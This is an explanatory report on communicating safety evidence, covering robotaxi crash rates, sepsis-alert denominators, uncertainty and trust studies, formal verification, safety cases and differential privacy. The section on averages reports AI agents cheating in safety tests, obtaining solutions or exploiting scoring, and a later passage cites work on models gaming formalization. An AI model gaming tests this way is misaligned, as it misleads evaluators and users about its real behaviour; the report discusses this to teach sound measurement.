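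The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument depends on the system and the way people use it staying the same. Waymo has added cities and changed its software, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its present cars than its recent miles are. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A rider therefore can't apply the figures to a snowy mountain road.

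Waymo also makes its mileage easier to picture, comparing it in one announcement to over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or more than 110,000 trips along Route 66. This gives readers a sense of scale, but they can't judge from it whether the distance is enough to measure how often an accident happens. That depends on how rare the accident is, so 300 lifetimes is plenty for measuring injuries but very little for measuring deaths, which are much rarer.

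### Averages, denominators and percentages of percentages

An average rate across many situations may not match the rate in any one of them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public record of its safety tests on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). Across 25 test scenarios, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. A model could reach a rate of about 4% by cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or by cheating in every run of a single scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, users whose work resembled that scenario would face cheating constantly, and everyone else would never see it.

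Even if the rate were the same in every scenario, it would not be the rate in a user's own work, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what that user asks for. A tester can help by publishing the rate for each scenario next to the average and describing the scenarios well enough for users to recognise their own tasks. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as cheating. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found two kinds of cheating, obtaining the solution and exploiting the way the test awards points. A tester who counts only one kind will report a lower rate for the same behaviour.

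Many misleading figures have a missing or unsuitable denominator, the total from which a count comes. "The software raised 23 correct alerts" could describe software that raised 25 alerts in total or 2,500. The same error can also hide an improvement. Waymo warns that a growing fleet will have more crashes each year even if it is getting safer, so readers should look at crashes per mile.

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on the denominator, and more than one denominator can be correct. The newer Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted once per hospital visit, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. When they counted every high score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, 2% to 4% were right. A nurse deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list needs the first figure, while a nurse deciding whether to interrupt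 a doctor now needs something closer to the second.

Exclusions can also shrink a denominator without readers noticing. The newer model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. In Michigan, they were 30% of all sepsis cases. Out of every 100 patients with sepsis there, the analysis included 70, and the model caught 60% of those, or 42. "Catches 60% of cases" is true of the patients in the analysis, but a doctor in the emergency department would see the model catch 42% of all cases.

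Relative and absolute risks can also conflict. A relative risk compares two rates, and an absolute risk is the rate itself. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). But their rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 71% below it in Phoenix, because human drivers crash more than three times as often in San Francisco. A passenger who wants to know how risky a ride is needs the absolute rate, while a city government estimating how many injuries robotaxis might prevent needs the difference from the human rate.

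Passengers don't think in millions of miles, so it helps to convert the crash rate into a risk per trip. Across all five cities, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. For a five-mile trip, that is about one injury crash in 300,000 trips with Waymo and one in 53,000 with a human driver. An injury crash here is any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the car. Waymo's safety page gives percentages and numbers of crashes side by side, so readers can do this conversion themselves. The company's June 2026 statement opens with percentages alone, and readers can't tell from "94% fewer" serious crashes whether the number fell from 50 to 3 or from 5,000 to 300.

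### Words such as "unlikely"

Writers often describe probabilities in words to avoid using figures. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied how members of the public interpret such words in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33%, and "very unlikely" as below 10%. When asked what probabilities they thought the panel meant, people gave widely varying answers that tended towards the middle of the scale. They took "very likely" to be less certain than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to be more probable, even when they could consult the definitions. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence.

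*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends the same combination for information about medicines. It is probably needed even more for safety results, because the probabilities are often far smaller than any on the climate panel's scale. An engineer might call a failure "unlikely" at one in 100,000, and a reader might take the word to mean one in five. The number of uses also matters, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses is unlikely for one person on one day but would happen about ten times a day in a service with a million daily uses.

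### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Adding "the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000" to a clean test result is more honest than leaving it out, but a company or hospital may fear that it will put people off. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough early test of this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

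On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement lowered it slightly. Single words had even less effect, and readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than those who saw "116,000".

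They also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding the range "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" after the 3.9% rate made readers see the figure as slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

The pattern has held up fairly well. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,519 people in 12 countries saw an early estimate that 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 would need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust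 in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, whether the figures described current deaths or predicted future ones.

These small effects may not be good news. A range of 10% to 34% is wide, and a reader who takes it in should rely much less on the 17% figure. In the UK study, people who saw a range did not rate the number as more uncertain than people who saw none. Similarly, when Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, it did not significantly change how uncertain readers thought the figure was. Some readers may keep their trust because they overlook the range. An explainer can make the range harder to overlook by saying what it means for the decision, for example: "At the low end we would need 10 beds for every 100 patients, and at the high end 34."

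Other studies also suggest that communicating uncertainty has small effects on trust on average. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which showed no effect individually. Only seven studies were free of major design flaws, and most of the 28 used invented communicators, whom readers had no history of trusting or distrusting. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it slightly.

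Telling people about uncertainty can also change what they do, sometimes for good reason. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States that gave people information on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. People who saw a margin of error were less inclined to wear glasses. The researchers call this logical, since an uncertain benefit is a weaker reason to act, and they note that stating uncertainty matters if the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. The margin of error also made the information seem less trustworthy in one version of the Norwegian trial, but had no clear effect on trustworthiness in the American one.

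Nearly all this research concerns official statistics and health advice, where readers are not operating a system and rarely find out whether the number was right. Users of an AI system sometimes do find out, and having admitted uncertainty may help most then. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read an invented statement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then told them that the finding had changed. Trust fell less if the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start. A developer who reports "no failures in 1,000 trials, so the rate could be up to 3 in 1,000" will have less to take back after the first failure than one who reports only that there were no failures.

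## Explaining what a mathematical proof or a safety argument covers

A system that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Formal verification can sometimes rule out a failure completely, because a proof covers every input in a stated range. But it rules out only the failures that the engineers described beforehand, and a reader told only that a system is "verified" does not know which ones those are.

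### From a specification to a proof

Suppose an automated investment adviser asks customers for their age and for a number from 1 to 10 showing how much risk they want to take. It then uses a formula to decide how much of their money to invest in shares:

percentage in shares = 5 × risk answer + 0.2 × (100 − age)

The engineers want to prove that risk-averse customers always get low-risk portfolios. (The adviser and its numbers are made up.) They take four steps:

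1. They write a specification. They define a risk-averse customer as one who answers 3 or lower, and a low-risk portfolio as one with at most 30% in shares.
2. They model the system. Here the model is just the formula, with ages from 18 to 100 and answers from 1 to 10. For a neural network, they would translate the whole network into a much larger set of formulas.
3. They run a solver, a program that searches for an input that breaks the specification. In this case it looks for a customer who answers 3 or lower and gets more than 30% in shares. It reasons about the formulas instead of trying customers one at a time.
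4. They get either a counterexample or a proof. The solver finds that an 18-year-old who answers 3 would have 15 + 16.4 = 31.4% in shares.

Tests on customers aged 30 to 70 would all have passed, because none of those who answered 3 or lower would have had more than 29% in shares. The engineers change 0.2 to 0.18 and run the solver again. The most that any risk-averse customer can now have in shares is 29.76%, so the property is true of every customer in the model.

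### What "verified" leaves out

A risk-averse customer could still be harmed, for example if the specification does not match what they want. Someone who answers 3 may be saving for a house next year and unable to afford any loss, so 30% in shares would be too much.

Gaps in a specification can be hard to see in symbols. Tausch and colleagues give this formula for their automated adviser (brackets added):

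∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

In words, for every customer *x*, if the customer is risk-averse then the portfolio *f*(*x*) is low-risk, and if the customer is risk-seeking then the portfolio may be high-risk. This does not guarantee that only customers who say they are comfortable with risk get riskier portfolios, although Tausch and colleagues describe it that way. A customer who answers 5 may be neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, and the adviser could then give that customer any portfolio without violating the formula. To guarantee this, the engineers would have to add the condition that every customer with a high-risk portfolio is risk-seeking.

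AI systems now write specifications too, and make similar mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of this ability, includes a problem where two numbers must have no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. An incorrect program could pass formal verification against such a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that AI translations of ordinary language into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, which can create false assurance.

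The model of the system may also be wrong. If the bank's database labels a fund "bonds" but the fund holds shares, the adviser will put too much into shares even though it follows its formula correctly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where a verified program can act unsafely because a sensor reading is wrong or an action has an unexpected effect. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of software often omit important behaviours, so a proof about the model may miss failures in the real program. These models also include states that the program never reaches, which can produce counterexamples that could never happen.

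Some inputs may fall outside the range that the proof covers. If the bank starts to offer accounts for children, a 10-year-old whose parents answer 3 will have 15 + 16.2 = 31.2% in shares. The proof is still correct, because it covers only ages 18 to 100.

Finally, the solver checked only what the specification covers. The adviser could charge ruinous fees or put the other 70% into one failing company's bonds without violating the specification. Even a system that never does anything forbidden may do its job badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* discusses a study in which software blocked most of the unsafe actions of AI agents handling transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

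*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls formal verification "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. An explanation for users should therefore include the assumptions along with the guarantee. One template is:

"We have proved that [property] for [conditions], assuming [what the model takes for granted]. The proof does not cover [exclusions]."

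A version of this for the adviser's customers might read, "If you answer 1, 2 or 3 to the risk question, we will never put more than 30% of your money in shares. We have proved this for customers aged 18 to 100, assuming our list of funds that hold shares is correct. The proof does not cover how safe your other investments are, and you could still lose money."

An explanation can't list everything a proof leaves out, so the writer should choose the exclusions that readers would otherwise assume the proof covers. Customers are likely to think that a "proved" adviser won't lose their money, so the explanation should say that it might. The explanation can omit power cuts, because few customers will think the adviser protects them from one.

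### Whether people can check a specification

Readers would need less explanation if they could check specifications themselves, and many researchers have assumed that they can. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) described the situations in which a self-driving car would crash using signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about time such as "between seconds 5 and 10, always stay below 10 metres per second". They wrote that the notation has an "easily understood" natural-language description.

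In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can interpret specifications of this kind. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, mostly members of the public, with some experts in formal methods.

Participants saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting close to stationary red robots. Beside the map was a specification limiting how the blue robot could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it. Everyone first had instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 specifications and earned money for each correct answer.

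Participants got 45% of their answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The errors tended to be dangerous ones. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To approve a specification correctly, a person has to establish that no losing plan exists, which takes much more work.

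Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Participants did prefer the text, however. A bank that translated its specification word for word into English could therefore expect customers to prefer the translation, but not to become much better at spotting gaps in the specification.

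People who were more familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), and the 13 most familiar were highly confident and no less so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues suspect that training in formal methods teaches people to construct rules, and that auditors or lawyers, who practise finding ways around rules, might do better. The experiment did not select anyone for those skills, so this is a guess.

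In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a different kind of training with 55 people, using a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw either three permitted routes that won or one permitted route that lost. For one of these two groups, the software rejected routes that broke the specification. The group that just answered got 62% right, while the groups that drew routes got 66% without feedback and 67% with it. These differences could easily be due to chance, but drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people took.

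Hurley and colleagues think that drawing winning routes may have distracted participants from the losing ones. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Software could help by generating behaviour that only just meets the specification, so that people judge the cases most likely to be wrong.

People seem to find single cases easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed earlier data from students and researchers who knew a related logic, and found that the participants did better when judging whether one sequence of events met a specification. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds on that ability. A user who wants a robot to pick something up and then deliver it accepts an example where the robot does these things in order and rejects one where it does both at once, without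 ever seeing a formula. The software discards every formula that conflicts with those answers, then shows the user a new example that satisfies some of the remaining formulas but not others.

The bank could test its specification on customers in the same way. It might ask, "A customer who answered 5 has all their money in shares. Is that acceptable?" Anyone who said no would have found the gap in the formula without reading it.

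### Checking that the proof is about the right thing

A reader who can't check a proof may still be able to check what it proves. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LeanSide* with university students writing proofs for a linear algebra course. Their system translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It then translates the Lean version back into ordinary language and shows it beside the student's own words, with a green mark if the step is verified.

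The researchers analysed 23 sessions in which students wrote proofs, rated their confidence and talked through the feedback. Students who doubted a proof that the system had marked as verified became more confident as they checked that each verified step matched what they had meant, not immediately on seeing the mark. One student who had rated their confidence as 2 out of 5 reacted to the result with, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising," and became more confident only after going through the steps.

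The students were right to check. Experts found that the system had changed the meaning of 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). Often, the system corrected a small error while translating, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise. The green mark then applied to a statement the student had not written. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) warns of the same weakness in plans to guarantee AI safety with proofs, since a formal system can guarantee that a proof is valid but not that the translation is faithful.

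Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps. They tended to miss a mistranslation when the step was green, because they looked at the steps with error messages first. Guo and colleagues made students click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before submitting their work, but most students left this until the end, after a mistranslation could already have misled them.

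Reading the formal code helped few of the 23 students. Twenty liked knowing that it existed but learned nothing more from it. Another discovered from the comments in the code that a step was true only because both sides of an equation were zero. A safety property can also hold trivially. For example, a proof that all risk-averse customers get low-risk portfolios would succeed if a mistake in the model meant that no customer counted as risk-averse.

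The study had no comparison group, and its participants were mostly computer science students checking statements they had written themselves. Bank customers have not written the specification, but they know what they want. After a customer answers the risk question, the bank could say, "We take your answer to mean that you want at most 30% of your money in shares. Is that right?" The customer can answer without understanding anything about the proof.

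### What the word "verified" does on its own

In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, people got the label without such a check, and the kind of assurance had almost no effect on their trust. Participants, recruited in Germany, had an imaginary €100,000 and decided how much their adviser should invest. The certified AI had a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, and the human adviser was also certified.

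The verified group read that the AI's "correct functioning has been formally proven" and that it reliably delivers the results it is supposed to. They also read that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in the AI's work. The introduction did not specify which property the proof covered, though participants could look at further information below it.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
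|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor rated dependability differed significantly between the three AI advisers, but people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no assurance. Tausch and colleagues regard this as a clearer picture of the system and a benefit of verification. However, they asked people whether they had an idea of how the adviser worked and did not test whether that idea was correct. People who feel informed by a label that contains little information may be less likely to ask what is missing.

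The question in the paper's title is whether formal verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". The evidence supports the part about trust, at least for this brief description, but not the part about investment. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with the other two AI advisers, but medians can jump when people favour round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, as these participants did. The differences between the AI advisers were not statistically significant in either means or ranks. Because the amounts varied so widely, the true average effect of verification compared with no assurance could plausibly range from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The verified group also had the highest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

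Participants then learned what had happened after five imaginary years. Half read that the adviser had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, with both the state of the market and the investment strategy given as reasons. The difference in outcome changed trust by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Tausch and colleagues expected a loss to damage trust more when the adviser had stronger assurance, but found no clear sign of this.

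A loss does not contradict a proof that the adviser respects customers' risk preferences. Participants could hardly have known that, since the introduction contained a general promise that the adviser would work correctly. They also had some reason to doubt this promise before they saw the result, because every group saw the same portfolio, which included cryptocurrencies. That must have looked odd to anyone who had just asked for low risk.

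The study used imaginary money and a short explanation, so Tausch and colleagues plan another with real incentives and a fuller account of verification. They advise companies to pay for formal verification only when the benefit is very clear and they can explain the results in a user-friendly way. But verification can also protect people who never hear of it, so running the solver that found the 18-year-old with too much in shares would have been worthwhile even if it had no effect on anyone's trust.

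### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

When safety depends on people and organisations as well as software, engineers can make a safety case instead of a mathematical proof. A solver can't prove that nurses will examine every patient or that managers will switch off a dangerous system.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical safety case for an AI system that criminals might use to invent new kinds of cyberattack. One claim is that the developer can detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument divides this claim into three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the developer shuts the system down within another day. These add up to seven days only if no time is lost between the stages, so the argument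 includes that assumption too. The evidence includes successful tests of the shutdown procedure.

A defeater is a reason why part of the argument might fail. It can attack the argument in three places:

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, so detection may take more than a day. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The team that ran the shutdown tests left the failed ones out of its report. |
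| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tests went well, but nobody was losing money during them. In a real emergency, managers may resist a shutdown. |

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which treats a claim as unsupported until someone has resolved every defeater against it or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. Until then, every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported, and strong evidence elsewhere in the safety case can't make up for the gap.

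They recommend appointing challengers, including some from outside the company, whose job is to find flaws. Siu and colleagues' experiment supports this, because people who had to judge whether a specification was safe tended to approve it. Barrett and colleagues also cite a case in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because they did not share the developers' tendency to look for confirmation that the system was safe.

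### Why one overall probability is hard to justify

An executive who has to approve the AI system may want a single figure for how likely the safety case is to be right. Barrett and colleagues compare this figure to the record of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine come true 19 times out of 20. Similarly, "we are 95% confident in this safety case" means there is a 5% chance that the argument does not support its conclusion. A reader could easily misread it to mean that the system fails in 5% of uses.

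The seven-day claim rests on seven parts: three pieces of evidence, an assumption behind each of them, and the assumption that no time is lost between stages. Barrett and colleagues give these parts made-up probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. If the parts are independent, the probability that all seven hold is their product:

(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. The seven doubts (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2) add up to 1.5. Since that is more than 1, the method gives a confidence of zero. So the same judgements can lead to a confidence of 17% or 0%, depending on the method.

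To reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3%. In a safety case with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. Experts can seldom justify such figures for events that have never happened, such as a new kind of cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several AI models play a panel of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

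The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, which they are not here, since a single budget cut could weaken monitoring, revision and shutdown together. The method penalises thoroughness too, because writing down another assumption always lowers the total, even if the assumption was there all along. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

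The numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the example, resolving the doubt about slow detection would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about managers would raise it only to 0.20. That is a reason to investigate detection first, even though nobody should take any of the three totals literally.

### Summarising the doubt that remains

Barrett and colleagues propose giving executives a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree, and the numerical confidence. They would add a signed statement from an evaluator explaining why they accept the claim, which doubts they explored and what evidence would change their mind. They also recommend defining terms such as "unacceptable risk" and testing the summary in a randomised trial, but they did not test their own diagram.

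A summary for executives is more useful if it describes the doubts that could change their decision, the consequences, and what the company can do about them. A rating such as "evidence: moderate" does not tell them what might go wrong. For the AI system, the summary might be: "We plan to take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. It could take weeks, because some past attacks went unnoticed that long. Managers might also delay the shutdown to keep customers happy. Giving an independent team the power to order the shutdown would reduce the risk of managers delaying it, but not the risk of an attack going unnoticed."

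Other readers need to know which assumptions depend on them. The hospital's safety case for its sepsis software assumed that nurses examine every patient anyway. Nurses don't need to read it, but they need an instruction based on it: "This software is safe to use only if you still examine every patient. If you are too short-staffed to do that, tell the ward manager straight away."

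## Explaining guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The bank's proof about its investment adviser covered every customer in the model. A probabilistic guarantee allows for exceptions, so a reader must understand both the probability and what it refers to. Researchers have tested explanations of two such guarantees on the public. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results of a data analysis. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

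### Privacy by coin flip

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many students at a school have used illegal drugs. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, describe a method called randomised response, which lets the researcher find out without learning for certain whether any one student has used them. Each student flips a coin in private and, if it lands heads, writes the truth. If it lands tails, the student flips again and writes "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

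A student who has used drugs has a 75% chance of writing "yes", and a student who hasn't has a 25% chance, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the writer has used drugs. The researcher can still estimate the share of students who have. If nobody had used drugs, about 25 students in 100 would write "yes", and if everybody had, about 75 would. If 40 in 100 write "yes", the share who have used drugs is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

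Differential privacy turns this idea into a measurable limit. An algorithm *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. In the drug survey, a "yes" is three times as likely from a student who has used drugs as from one who hasn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε (epsilon) is about 1.1. If students roll a die instead, and flip a coin only when they roll a 1, the ratio rises to 11 and ε to about 2.4. This makes the estimate more accurate but protects the students less.

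Few people can interpret ε directly, so it helps to convert it. Let *p* be the chance that a reported yes-or-no answer is true. With as little randomness as ε allows, *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^ε, and therefore

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−ε)

*From Theory to Comprehension* (Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch, 2024) uses this formula to explain ε as a risk. At ε = 0, a reported answer is true half the time, which is no better than a guess. It is true about 73% of the time at ε = 1 and about 95% at ε = 3.

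A reader also needs to know what the ε covers. If it covers a single answer, ε = 9 gives practically no protection, because the reported answer is true 99.99% of the time. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro instead applied ε = 9 to a whole table of 200 websites that a person might have visited, where each entry had a 49% chance of being false. Each entry revealed little, but the small leaks from all 200 added up. Leaks also add up when a question is repeated. If a company asks the same question in eleven surveys at ε = 1, with fresh randomness each time, the majority of a person's reported answers will match the truth about 95% of the time.

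### Giving people the odds

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of ε on 963 people in the United States. Participants imagined that their company had asked whether they felt supported by their manager. In this scenario, they wanted to answer "no", all their colleagues would answer "yes", and the manager might retaliate. The company would add random noise to the number of "no" answers before reporting it to the manager.

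Some participants read the odds that the manager would believe they had answered "no", as counts out of 100 possible reports:

| ε | If the employee stays out of the survey | If the employee answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants each saw the odds for one value of ε. Others saw the same odds with a grid of 100 small icons, and others saw sample reports that gave five possible totals for each choice. One comparison group had no privacy protection, and another read a standard description of differential privacy that left out ε.

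The odds compare two choices open to the employee. Earlier researchers compared sharing data with a world in which nobody collected any, which an employee can't bring about. The odds also depend on how the company adds noise. At ε = 4, the manager guesses correctly in 93 of 100 reports here, while the formula for randomised response gives 98, which is the worst case. Anyone explaining the odds should state which figure they are using.

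Participants answered two true-or-false questions. One was whether the manager was more likely to suspect them if they answered "no", and the other was whether the manager was more than twice as likely to do so. Those who read the odds scored much better than those who saw sample reports, with an odds ratio of 4.7 for text alone and 7.6 for text with icons. People who saw the icons even did better than the group with no protection, who had no probabilities to understand. People with better number skills scored higher. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports the same pattern from earlier research on explaining privacy risks.

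People were less willing to share their data when ε was higher and privacy therefore weaker. Nanayakkara and colleagues estimated that the odds of someone sharing at ε = 4 were less than half the odds at ε = 0.1. People with calibrated trust would behave this way, although the choice was hypothetical. All three explanations also led to more sharing than the standard description. The sample reports led to the most, so a company that chose its explanation by how many people agreed to share would have chosen the one people understood worst.

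Some participants cared less about being found out than about whether an honest answer would improve their workplace. The noise that protects them also makes the report less accurate, and the odds they were given did not cover this loss of accuracy. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) argues that people deciding whether to share data need to hear about the benefits as well as the risks.

### Consequences and mechanisms

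People also need to know whom the guarantee protects them from. In the local model of differential privacy, each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey. In the central model, an organisation collects the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker, a court or an employee could still obtain the exact data unless another safeguard prevents it.

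In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) first interviewed people about ways of explaining differential privacy. Two of the four who saw a diagram of the central model said its "privacy barrier" would keep hackers out, although the diagram put the hackers on the same side as the data. The researchers then dropped the diagrams and surveyed 698 people, who imagined that a non-profit wanted their medical records. Some read how the technology modifies data, some read a metaphor about disguising it, and some saw a label showing whether each of five kinds of people or organisations could see their information. Others saw combinations of these, or an existing text.

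Every version with the label raised scores by about one question in five compared with the existing text. The process description and the metaphor did not raise scores, either alone or together, though together they made people feel that they understood better. The label had an advantage because it listed exactly the facts that the questions covered. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues accept this but argue that it may not be a problem if those are the facts people need.

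Describing the process may still help people believe the label. Many participants asked how the protection worked, and the label with a process description produced more trust than the existing text. Adding the metaphor removed that gain, so the finding is tentative. No explanation significantly changed how many people were willing to share.

In other experiments too, people felt better informed than they were. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues gave 90 Berlin students, most of them in science or engineering, one of three explanations of the same guarantee. On a scale from 0 to 1, students rated their understanding at 0.45 after the mathematical definition, 0.64 after a percentage risk and 0.65 after randomised response. Their scores on test questions were 0.43, 0.51 and 0.50 respectively, about what they would have got by guessing.

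Wen, Jia and colleagues (2023) had more success with a picture in *The influence of explanation designs on user understanding differential privacy*. Users clicked a button to draw a ball from a box with 5 yellow balls, which stood for their true record, and 15 green ones, which stood for 15 false records. In a survey of 228 people, correct answers about protection from large organisations rose by 51.4% after the illustration and hardly at all after a written explanation. People who learned more were not necessarily more willing to share their data.

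Wen and colleagues give the ε for this box as ln 3. But the true record is five times as likely to come out as any particular false one, so by the definition ε is ln 5. If specialists can attach the wrong ε to an explanation, it makes sense to publish the odds beside ε so that readers can notice a mismatch.

### Privacy theater

A company could advertise differential privacy while choosing an ε so large that it protects nobody. Critics call this "privacy theater", and Smart, Sood and Vaccaro tested whether this works. They asked 308 people to upload their browsing history for 200 websites, and let them believe until the end that the upload was real. The software would supposedly flip 1%, 25% or 49% of the entries. Some participants read a text from Uber that didn't mention the setting, some read one from Apple that gave ε as a number without explaining it, and some read how many of their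 200 entries would change.

Neither the text nor the setting had a significant effect on sharing, and a larger repeat of the study found no effect either. Participants said whether they would share before they read anything about privacy, and 76% gave the same answer afterwards. Only 36% were unwilling at the start, and many of the others said that they had nothing to hide, trusted the researchers or wanted to help.

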